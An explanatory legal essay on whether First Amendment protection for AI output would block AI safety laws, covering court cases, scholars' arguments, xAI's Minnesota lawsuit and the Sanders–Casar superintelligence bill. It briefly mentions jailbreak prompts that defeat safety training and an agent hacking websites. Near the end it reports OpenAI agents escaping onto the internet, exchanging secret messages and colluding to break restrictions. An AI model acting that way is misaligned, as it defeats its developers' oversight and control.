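# Would constitutional speech protection for AI block safety regulation?

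## How free speech law reaches a safety rule

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech." It binds the states as well as Congress, and courts enforce it by striking down laws or by barring officials from applying them to particular people. AI safety laws, some in force and many only proposed, aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn statistical patterns from text and then write answers, essays or computer code on request. Because their output reads like speech, a company that opposes a safety law can argue that the law restricts speech. American courts have not settled whether or when that argument should succeed.

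Legal writers disagree about whether it is more dangerous to protect AI output as speech or to leave it unprotected. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that any effective safety law must limit what models may "say," and that such limits would face the Constitution's hardest tests if courts treated model output as protected speech. Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that officials who can dictate what a model may not say can also dictate what it must say, and could quietly reshape what hundreds of millions of people learn. The two are partly discussing different laws. Salib is concerned with weapons and cyberattacks, while most of the proposals Barthold attacks would keep minors away from companion chatbots or stop chatbots from giving professional advice. Salib concedes that a narrow rule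 against instructions for the nerve agent VX might survive even the hardest test, and Barthold accepts regulation of an AI company's cybersecurity, data practices and energy use.

### The questions a court asks

A judge who hears such a challenge first asks whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all. Lawyers call this coverage and distinguish it from protection, which means that the First Amendment shields the activity from a particular law. Courts uphold many laws that restrict covered activity. Texas, for example, requires certain commercial websites that publish sexual material to check that their visitors are adults. The First Amendment covers an adult's access to much of that material, but the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

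For historical reasons, the Court treats some speech as outside the First Amendment, including obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. These exceptions give a safety regulator limited room. The government can punish incitement, for example, only if the speaker meant to bring about imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. Salib points out that a model can give dangerous answers against its makers' wishes, which leaves no human intent to prove, and that a useful safety rule has to apply long before the harm is imminent.

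If the First Amendment does cover the activity, the judge next asks what kind of law this is. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on instructions for making toxins is a clear example, since it applies to them only because of their content. A content-neutral law, such as a noise ordinance that cuts short a loud concert, burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Other laws regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. In 1968, the Supreme Court viewed the federal ban on destroying draft cards this way, even though protesters burned the cards to make a point. A law that mentions no subject can still count as content-based if the government can justify it only by pointing to what people say.

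A legislature's label for a law does little to settle whether the law regulates speech. Colorado forbade licensed counselors to practice "conversion therapy" on minors and defended the ban as a rule about medical treatment. Kaley Chiles, the counselor who sued, only talks with her clients. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine justices agreed that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech and discriminated by viewpoint, the form of content regulation that courts tolerate least. It discriminated because Chiles could support a client through a gender transition but could not help a client who hoped to change sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test than they had used.

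Chiles is a human speaker, so the ruling bears on a model's output only if a court first accepts that the First Amendment covers that output or someone's access to it. If a court does, a state would gain little by calling a rule about model output "product safety."

### The tests, and how often laws survive them

Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least speech-restrictive means. Laws rarely survive this test. The Supreme Court said in the Texas case that it had only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and passed. In that case, from 2010, it upheld a federal ban on knowingly giving material support to foreign terrorist groups, and even then it deferred to the executive branch on national security. Laws survive more often across the federal courts as a whole. Salib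 cites a 2006 survey of those courts' decisions, in which a non-trivial fraction of laws survived, to reject the old saying that strict scrutiny is always fatal.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that are content-neutral or that burden speech only incidentally. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than needed. The government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method or solve the whole problem at once. Laws often survive this test, which the Supreme Court calls deferential.

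If a law does not restrict protected speech, even incidentally, courts apply only rational-basis review, the test for ordinary economic regulation. The law needs only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim, and judges uphold it if any conceivable facts would make it sensible, so almost every law passes.

The choice among the three tests can decide a case before anyone argues about evidence. In the Texas case, the trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law take effect. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. Much of the argument over AI is likewise about which test applies.

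*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes two further standards that courts can apply to rules requiring a company to publish information. Both are for commercial speech, a category that centers on advertising and other speech tied to a sale. The more lenient standard, named after the *Zauderer* case, lets the government require purely factual and uncontroversial statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and don't burden the company too heavily. Courts uphold most disclosure laws under it. The *Central Hudson* standard is a form of intermediate scrutiny that requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. Laws can also pass this test, though that is less certain. If a court decides that the required statement isn't commercial speech, it usually starts with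 strict scrutiny.

The judge then applies the test to the law, and the result depends partly on the form of the lawsuit. A facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, succeeds under the First Amendment only if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones. A company can instead challenge only the law's application to itself, as Chiles did. A court might therefore block a safety statute's application to one developer and leave it in force for the rest.

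### Seven kinds of safety rule

Some safety proposals govern how developers build a model, and others govern what happens after its release. Many apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several raise the problem of prior restraint, which is a government order or permit requirement that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unlawful.

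| Kind of rule | What it does | The speech objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training and computing power | Caps the computing power, or restricts the data or methods, that a developer may use | Choosing data and training goals is editorial work, so the limit burdens expression at its source |
| Pre-deployment testing | Makes a developer check a model for dangerous abilities before release | The rule delays speech and judges it by its content |
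| Licensing | Bars training or release without government permission | A permit requirement for speech is a prior restraint |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Stops a developer from publishing the learned numbers that, with its architecture, make up a working model | Code can be speech, so a ban on publishing it is a ban on speech |
| Output controls | Requires that a model not produce certain material | A ban on a subject is content-based |
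| Disclosure | Makes a developer publish safety plans, risk assessments or summaries of training data | The government is forcing a company to speak |
| Liability | Lets injured people sue the developer | Damages for words punish speech and push companies to censor themselves |

Salib argues that safety law must reach a model's outputs because training, not a human author, produces the model's weights, and no one can read them well enough to certify that they are safe. A regulator therefore has to let the developer train the model, look at what it produces and attach legal consequences to the results. On this account, a testing rule or a license condition is partly an output control, because the content of the model's answers triggers the penalty.

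Salib would also let milder material, such as recipes for tear gas or rat poison, trigger the rule, because users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safety training. Including this material makes the rule more useful but harder to defend as the least restrictive means. By contrast, an inspector can check compliance with a cap on computing power, or a duty to guard weights against theft, without reading any of the model's answers.

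Barthold argues that even liability, which a court imposes only after someone has suffered harm, threatens free speech, because a duty of care amounts to a duty to censor when the product is speech. The argument relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that held booksellers responsible for obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. A bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. The precedent is strongest against liability without fault, as in *Smith*, and weaker against a suit over a danger that the company knew about and ignored.

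### What remains unsettled

All of these objections depend on whether the First Amendment covers a model's output or its weights, which the Supreme Court has never decided. It came closest in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. A majority described a platform's arrangement of its feed as protected editorial activity. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that majority but asked in a concurring opinion whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an LLM decide which posts are hateful.

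A trial judge soon considered that doubt in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide, and the company asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused. According to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, but found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. The case later settled, so the ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view.

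The closest precedents for model weights concern ordinary software. In *Bernstein* (1999), a dispute over export licenses for encryption programs, a federal appeals court treated source code, the form that programmers write and read, as a means of expressing scientific ideas. Two other appeals courts held in *Junger* (2000) and *Corley* (2001) that code can be both expressive and functional, and that its function counts in the government's favor. The *Bernstein* opinion isn't binding, because the court withdrew it for a rehearing that never took place (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*), and lower courts have weighed code's expression and function differently. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine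 and convey almost nothing to a human reader. An opponent could reply that a model's function is to produce expression, so function and expression are harder to separate in a model than in an encryption program.

A disagreement about whose right is at stake underlies the case law. Barthold argues that the developer has a right because it selects the training data, sets the goals of training and builds the guardrails, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. Salib answers that developers build these systems to say almost anything, including things the developers have never thought of and would reject, so the output is no more their speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. Mark and Scher argue that the user has a right, because the user writes with an LLM as with any other tool and doesn't lose protection when the tool garbles the message. Salib also disputes this, arguing that people prompt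 a model to get something they didn't already have in mind.

Some lawyers conclude that nobody is speaking when an AI model produces output. Austin and Levy (2025) warn that protecting machine learning output would depart radically from earlier First Amendment law. According to Lawfare's summary, they argue that no human speaker knows what a model will output as it generates it.

The last theory rests on the listener's rights, and it is the hardest for a regulator to escape because it doesn't need a human speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the rights of the person receiving the mail. Barthold reads the case as support for a right to receive information whatever its source, though humans wrote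 the propaganda in that case. Salib accepts that listeners have an interest in AI output but places it outside the core of the First Amendment. In Salib's scheme, the core covers speech that belongs to a rights-holder, while listening and the tools people use to speak fall in a "penumbra" around it, where judges apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. The two sides can therefore agree that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers and still disagree widely about how much it protects them.

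## How protecting AI output could defeat output controls

Salib argues that a useful safety law has to stop a model from designing a virus, writing an attack on a hospital's computers or tricking an official into giving away access to a secure system. In each case, the danger comes from the model's output. Other measures deal with one danger at a time. Taking critical systems off the internet, for instance, would make them harder to hack but do nothing about bioterrorism. Salib therefore considers rules on outputs central to safety law.

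The penalties would vary with the danger. A developer whose model regularly gave highly dangerous answers might have to withhold the model or even destroy it. If the dangerous answers were rare and only mildly dangerous, the developer might be liable for each one. Salib wants some rules to apply before release because lawsuits alone can't deter a catastrophe. No company could pay for the damage done by a pandemic, and a threat to collect more than a company owns gives it no extra reason to be careful.

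### Why Salib expects the rules to fail

Salib notes that instructions for making a toxin differ from instructions for making bubble bath only in their content. If the First Amendment protects both as somebody's speech, a law that bans only the toxin instructions would normally face strict scrutiny.

Salib doubts that the "buffer zone" of milder recipes, such as those for tear gas and rat poison, would survive that test. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), which Salib cites, the Supreme Court kept a federal law on online sexual material blocked because filtering software might protect children while restricting less speech.

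A law without the buffer would have a better chance in court, but Salib thinks it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The incitement exception fits AI poorly because there is no human intent to prove, and other exceptions have a similar problem. The government can't punish a threat unless the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would see it as threatening, and defamation usually requires proof of carelessness or worse.

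### From "protected" to "unregulable"

Salib's strongest point is that rules about an AI's answers are rules about content. In *Chiles*, the counseling case, the Supreme Court repeated that laws regulating speech based on its subject or communicative content are presumptively unconstitutional.

Strict scrutiny is less certain to follow. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that the Court has often reviewed content-based laws less strictly when they pose no realistic threat of officials suppressing ideas. Her example was a 2024 decision upholding a restriction on trademarks. A ban on nerve-agent recipes takes no side in a public debate, so it could plausibly receive the same treatment. However, only two justices signed that opinion, and they left open how the point applies even to health care.

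The lawyer Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that current law does require strict scrutiny, the hardest test, for some AI regulation, but mainly for rules about model weights. Developers choose and arrange the text that a model learns from, much as an editor compiles an anthology, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis concludes that limits on a language model's size, development or distribution restrict pure speech and must meet that test. Salib and two co-authors had objected that nobody can read weights, and Paradis replies that nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM either. Unlike a disc, a model generally doesn't hold a faithful copy of what went into it, but Paradis finds nothing in current law that makes this difference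 matter.

Paradis is less worried about dangerous instructions. For at least half a century, courts have treated rules against distributing instructions as rules about expressive conduct, which face only intermediate scrutiny. Appeals courts have given governments considerable room to punish people who distribute instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture or murder for hire. Paradis therefore expects precedent to support a law that stops AI systems from generating such instructions. On this view, the output controls that Salib worries about most are easier to defend than limits on the models themselves.

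That reassurance has two weaknesses. The older cases concerned people who distributed instructions, so a court could examine what they knew and intended. And Paradis wrote before *Chiles*, in which the Court took a narrow view of when a restriction on speech counts as a restriction on conduct.

A law can survive strict scrutiny, as one did in the terrorism case *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach listed groups how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law. The government argued that its ban on "material support" regulated conduct. The Court held that the ban regulated the plaintiffs' speech based on its content, but upheld it anyway. If the government can ban teaching peaceful negotiation to these groups, it has a reasonable chance of defending a ban on help with nerve agents, provided a court finds its evidence of danger strong enough.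 However, the *Holder* law covered only help to groups that officials had already listed, while an output control would limit what a model can tell anyone.

Protection would therefore threaten broad output controls much more than narrow ones. To show that it endangers safety law in general, Salib has to show that narrow controls are nearly useless. The technical evidence for this is that users quickly found prompts that defeated the safety training of models such as GPT-4. A government defending a buffer zone would need similar evidence about the models its law covers, including evidence that models that explain rat poison are more likely to explain something worse.

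### One refusal rule, two classifications

Suppose Congress required developers to make their models refuse to help build chemical or biological weapons. A developer that sued would call this a rule about content, because it applies to answers based on their subject. The rule would also stop an answer before anyone received it. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that model outputs generally aren't speech, but they accept that if the First Amendment did protect outputs, a ban on telling users how to build a bomb might count as a prior restraint.

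The government would then have to explain why it couldn't rely on narrower measures, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders or prosecuting people who begin to build a weapon. It would also have to justify a rule that leads a cautious model to refuse harmless questions, such as a toxicologist's question about treating exposure. In the rule's favor, it restricts practical help rather than opinions, so a user could still ask the model to discuss the history of chemical warfare or argue against the treaty that bans it.

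The government would prefer to call the refusal rule a rule about a dangerous function. *Chiles* leaves two ways to make that case. One is that the government may restrict speech integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as speech that promotes the sale of contraband. An answer that coaches someone through building a weapon fits this well. But the rule also covers the same answer to a curious student, which does not fit because the student is not committing a crime.

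The government may also restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires, for instance, applies to someone who burns a flag in protest. This rule fits written instructions poorly because their danger depends on their content, which a reader can understand and follow.

The functional argument is stronger when the model acts on its own. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers told an assistant built on GPT-4 to hack a website but didn't suggest a method. It exploited 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities they tested. Attack code can do damage without anyone reading it, so a rule against launching the attack resembles an ordinary ban on hacking. A court could reasonably treat this part of a refusal rule as regulating conduct while still treating the ban on written explanations as regulating speech.

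If courts accepted the function label, the rule would probably face intermediate scrutiny. Salib thinks it would pass as long as regulators left general chemistry alone and limited the rule to material help with "especially dangerous compounds." That limit is hard to reconcile with the buffer zone, since the rule covers tear gas and rat poison precisely because they are less dangerous. Regulators might have to drop some of the buffer even under this more forgiving test.

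### Putting outputs in a weaker category

Salib would avoid strict scrutiny by denying that outputs are protected speech. One way to do this is to treat a model as a speaker without constitutional rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit to the country. The Supreme Court held that the Belgian, as a foreigner abroad, had no First Amendment claim. The professors had an interest in listening, but the government could override it with a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. If chatbot users have only the same kind of interest as the professors, preventing chemical attacks is more than enough reason to restrict what they receive.

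The law professor Cass Sunstein considers *Mandel* a narrow ruling about immigration. Salib responds by citing *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court gave strong speech protection to a foreign union organizer whom the government wanted to deport. The organizer already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a case unrelated to immigration, in which the Court let California's prisons refuse journalists' requests for face-to-face interviews with particular inmates, even though the journalists wanted to listen.

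These cases support Salib's distinction between speaking and listening, but they don't prove that listeners always have such weak rights. *Mandel* concerned the border and *Pell* concerned a prison, two places where judges often defer to officials. The government lost *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, which involved neither setting. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about making dissidents identify themselves, rather than about listening. A court that rejected this reading would have good reason to give chatbot users more protection.

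A drawback of the lenient test is that it might permit a rule against chatbots explaining communism, unless a judge found that the official reason for the rule was a pretext. In *Mandel*, the Court applied this test and let the government enforce a law that excluded people for advocating communism.

Salib's other argument treats a model as a tool for producing speech, like a loudspeaker or a theater. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), a city restricted where adult cinemas could operate. Officials had to look at what a cinema showed to know whether the law applied, but the Court used intermediate scrutiny because the city's aim was to prevent crime. Salib argues that a weapons rule likewise identifies outputs by their content to prevent deaths. The analogy is imperfect because an adult cinema could move elsewhere in the city, while a refusal rule removes the answer from every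 model it covers. Salib responds that people could still write and publish with other tools, and use AI for almost everything else.

Atkinson and colleagues would go further. They argue that speech requires an intention to communicate, and that a general-purpose model has none because it only predicts which words are likely to come next. Without speech, they say, users have at most a weak right to receive the output, and the government can regulate much more freely. They limit the claim to large general-purpose models and allow that some outputs may be protected when a developer directs a model toward a particular message, though a light filter wouldn't be enough. A company that closely trains its model on how to answer would surely claim to have done more than apply a light filter.

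Salib is a useful critic here because he reaches a similar practical result without relying on a theory of machine minds. Atkinson and colleagues compare models to "stochastic parrots," systems that assemble words by probability without understanding them. Salib considers the strongest version of that idea disproved, since models solve problems that were not in their training data. He also points out that people can learn from an answer whether or not the model understood it. This makes some protection for listeners easier to defend than none.

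### What *Chiles* means for AI advice

Some proposals would stop chatbots from acting as therapists, lawyers or doctors. Before 2026, a state could have defended such a ban by arguing that professional advice is conduct rather than speech. Two lower courts accepted that argument in *Chiles* and applied rational-basis review to Colorado's law, but the Supreme Court rejected it for treatment that consists only of talk.

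Colorado also argued that states have always regulated substandard care. The Court answered that licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession and don't let a state dictate a professional's point of view. This leaves room for a rule that a chatbot may not pose as a licensed therapist, which resembles an ordinary rule against fraud. A ban on the advice itself would be harder to defend. Colorado conceded that "life coaches" and other unlicensed people could lawfully say what Chiles wanted to say. A state that lets life coaches talk to clients about anxiety would have to explain why it forbids chatbots from doing the same.

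The opinion treated malpractice suits more favorably. A patient who sues must prove that the professional breached a duty and that the breach caused an injury, and the Court said that such demanding requirements can leave enough room for protected speech. A law letting injured users sue over bad advice would therefore be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one fining a company whenever its chatbot gives bad advice.

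The wording of a ban would matter too. Colorado's law favored one viewpoint, but a ban on chatbots giving any mental health advice would not, so it would raise the question that Kagan left open.

The Court ruled only on Colorado's law as applied to one counselor's conversations, and did not strike down the ban on physical treatments. Reactions to the decision went further. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned in a passage quoted by CAFE that treatments made up entirely of speech might become "effectively unregulatable." NetChoice, a trade group that challenges internet laws in court, announced that the "labeling game" was over.

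### xAI's challenge to Minnesota

A lawsuit is challenging a Minnesota law that controls AI output. The law targets "nudification," the use of AI to undress people in photographs. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*).

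Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI claims that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on content and is overbroad, meaning that it covers too much lawful speech. The company also objects to strict liability, arguing that the law makes a company liable whenever a user manages to make a forbidden image, whether or not the company knew or intended it. xAI says its own policies already prohibit sexualized images of real people without their consent.

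Under strict liability, the state doesn't have to prove what a developer or a model intended, and proving intent is one of the difficulties Salib identifies. Strict liability also makes *Smith*, the bookseller case, a closer precedent, because a company that can't reliably prevent every forbidden image may block many lawful ones too.

On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement that helped xAI without fully adopting its case. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

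Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long to ask. On July 31, he denied an emergency order because xAI had requested it nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On September 4, he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. Courts deciding whether to grant one consider the challenger's chance of winning, whether the challenger faces harm that a later victory couldn't repair, and the interests of the other side and the public. Frank reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, and found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply." He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment.

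The company appealed the same day. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, blocked enforcement while it considers the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. The judges may doubt that the law is constitutional, or they may have thought xAI shouldn't risk $500,000 penalties before they heard the case.

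## Regulating training, computing power and deployment as conduct

Minnesota's law is open to a speech challenge because it applies to what a model produces. A legislature can avoid some of these challenges by regulating something other than output, such as how much computing power a developer uses, how it guards the model's weights or what equipment it lets the model operate. Courts have long allowed governments to regulate conduct, even when the conduct also carries a message.

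The blog essay *LLMs and SCOTUS* argues that almost all AI regulation is illegal because AI output is speech, though its author bets that the Supreme Court would side with the government. The essay says the government has no more right to regulate AI than to regulate the New York Times. But the Times has to pay ordinary taxes and obey labor, antitrust and fire-safety law, so the comparison supports more regulation than the essay allows. One reader replied that at best only the output is speech, while most possible AI rules, including those on training data and safety testing, target conduct. But courts sometimes protect the making of speech too, so calling training "conduct" doesn't settle whether the Constitution protects it.

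### The draft card and the bookstore

The test for laws that restrict expressive conduct comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the draft-card case. David O'Brien burned his card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and a jury convicted him under a federal law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and said that such a law is valid if it meets four conditions:

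1. The government has the constitutional power to pass it.
2. It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
4. Its incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further that interest.

The Court upheld the draft-card law because the cards had practical uses, such as proving that a man had registered. O'Brien argued that Congress had really wanted to silence protesters, but the Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law over legislators' motives. Later decisions relaxed the fourth condition, producing today's intermediate scrutiny.

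The third condition is the hardest for AI. A government could adopt the same cap on training because it fears what people will learn from a model or because it fears what the model will do by itself, and a court would view the second reason more favorably.

Some laws escape even the *O'Brien* test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), officials near Buffalo, New York, tried to close an adult bookstore for a year because customers were using it for prostitution and public sex. The store said that closing it would stop the sale of books. The Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment didn't apply, since the sexual activity expressed nothing and the law covered any building used for prostitution. Nearly every legal penalty makes it harder for somebody to speak, the Court reasoned, and that alone can't turn a public health law into a speech law. (New York's highest court later protected the store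 under the state constitution, which can go further than the federal one.)

Under *Arcara*, a court must still consider free speech if the conduct that broke the law was itself expressive, as in *O'Brien*, or if the law appears to regulate something inexpressive but inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. AI developers would try to fit their cases into one of these two situations.

### When making speech counts as speech

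Opponents of such regulation would start by arguing that a government can silence people as effectively by preventing them from producing speech as by preventing them from publishing it. The Supreme Court wrote in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, that it makes no difference whether a law applies to creating, distributing or consuming speech. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012) when it protected the recording of police officers at work in public. Although pressing a recorder's button is conduct, banning it would also prevent the recording.

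A developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) to argue that training an AI model counts as speech because it turns existing information into new information. In that case, pharmacies were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont required the doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell the records for marketing or drug companies could use them for that purpose. The state argued that it was regulating access to a commodity. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, explaining that creating and sharing information counts as speech. The dissenters considered the law ordinary business regulation.

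The facts of *Sorrell* limit that argument. Vermont let others, including researchers, obtain the same records, so its law disfavored one message (marketing) and one group of speakers (drug companies). The majority also repeated that governments may regulate commerce and conduct in ways that incidentally burden speech. A ban on training on stolen medical records would probably be easier to defend than a ban on training on criticism of the government.

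The closest precedent for regulating computing power is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974, only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers owed any tax, and the Star Tribune's publisher paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax without finding that anyone had meant to punish the newspaper. It reasoned that a state that could tax the press separately could threaten a higher tax to influence what the press printed. A general tax carries less of this risk because legislators who raise it must answer to everyone else who pays it.

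### Computing power compared with ink

Mark and Scher's view that a model's hardware falls outside the First Amendment is too simple to guide legislation. Paper and ink are physical goods too, and the Supreme Court still struck down Minnesota's tax on them. A computing cap with a high threshold would also share a problem with that tax, because it would burden a few large developers, just as the tax's $100,000 exemption left a few large publishers paying.

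The main difference is the reason for singling out certain businesses. Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing other businesses as well. If very large training runs create a special danger, a government can't reduce it by regulating businesses that don't conduct them. *Minneapolis Star* allowed different treatment if a special characteristic of the press justified it. The Court relied on that idea in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), when it chose intermediate scrutiny for a law that made cable companies carry local television channels. The special characteristic in that case was cable companies' control of the wire into the home, which other media lacked.

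The Court reasoned similarly in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which concerned a law banning the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law unanimously. They found that China's potential access to data on some 170 million American users justified treating TikTok differently. A law that names one company singles out its target more narrowly than any computing threshold, so the decision is encouraging for a government that can document its reason for setting one.

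Computing power also differs from ink in that more of it in training generally makes a model more capable, while more ink prints more copies. A developer under a cap could still publish any opinion, and its model could still discuss any subject, though the model might do so less well. A developer could compare the cap to a limit on how long authors may go to school. The fourth *O'Brien* condition would require a court to weigh that burden.

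Powerful chips can also train systems that forecast weather or predict the shapes of proteins, so a cap on all training above a given size would single out expression less than a cap that named language models. The latter would look more like the ink tax.

### Four rules put to the test

A rule might require developers to tell a federal agency when they start a training run above a computing threshold, where it takes place and how much computing power it uses. President Biden's 2023 executive order required similar reports, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. A court would probably uphold a duty to report such facts, even though it compels speech, as the rules on tax returns and workplace injury reports also do. The legal risk grows when the agency asks for opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept part of a California law blocked because it made online companies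 assess, in reports that the state could demand, how their services might expose children to harmful content. Requiring a developer to report how many chips it uses is therefore legally safer than requiring it to assess what harmful ideas its model might spread.

A cap on the size of training runs is harder to defend because it prohibits larger runs altogether. Courts would most likely apply the *O'Brien* test if they treated training as expressive at all. Paradis, who compares training to compiling an anthology, would apply strict scrutiny instead. Under *O'Brien*, the government would have a substantial interest in preventing loss of control over an AI system. It would also need evidence that size predicts danger closely enough, and a reason why testing or better security would not be enough. The case for the cap would weaken if officials defended it mainly by describing the bad advice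 that larger models give.

A duty to protect model weights from theft is the easiest to defend. It resembles a rule about bank vaults, and the developer can still say whatever it wants and offer its model to the public. *Arcara* suggests that a court might not apply the First Amendment at all. The answer changes if the rule also forbids a developer from publishing its own weights. Voluntary publication isn't theft, and the developer would argue that the government has banned a publication in the name of security.

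The last rule forbids developers from giving AI agents certain powers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, moving money or sending emails, with little supervision. A legislature might prohibit connecting one to the controls of a power grid, or letting it copy itself onto outside computers. The Supreme Court held in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) that people don't gain a right to break the law by using words to do it. For example, a bank robber isn't protected because he made his demand in a written note. The holding would count against a developer who argued that an agent's actions are speech because it acts by writing text or code.

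Agents also weaken the speech claim because they make each theory of whose right is at stake harder to apply. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, in July 2026 more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The messages were in English, and one read "We should obey collective." But OpenAI hadn't chosen to say these things, and no human was reading them during that time. A rule on how developers must contain such agents wouldn't restrict any message that a person was trying to send or receive.

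The free speech claim is stronger when an agent's job is to communicate. A newspaper might use an agent to publish election results, and a campaign might use one to write to voters. A law against giving agents "the power to publish" would directly burden both. Legislators can avoid this by naming the specific powers to restrict, such as operating physical equipment or entering computers without permission.

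### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress, combines several of these rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on September 23, 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

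The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and would last until the new department had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the "corporate death penalty." The bill has not passed, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

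The pause looks most like a conduct rule, because it depends on the amount of computation and applies whatever the model is for. A developer would still cite *Minneapolis Star* and argue that a pause with no fixed end restricts more than a cap does. The charters and approvals raise a separate problem because they require permission before speech.

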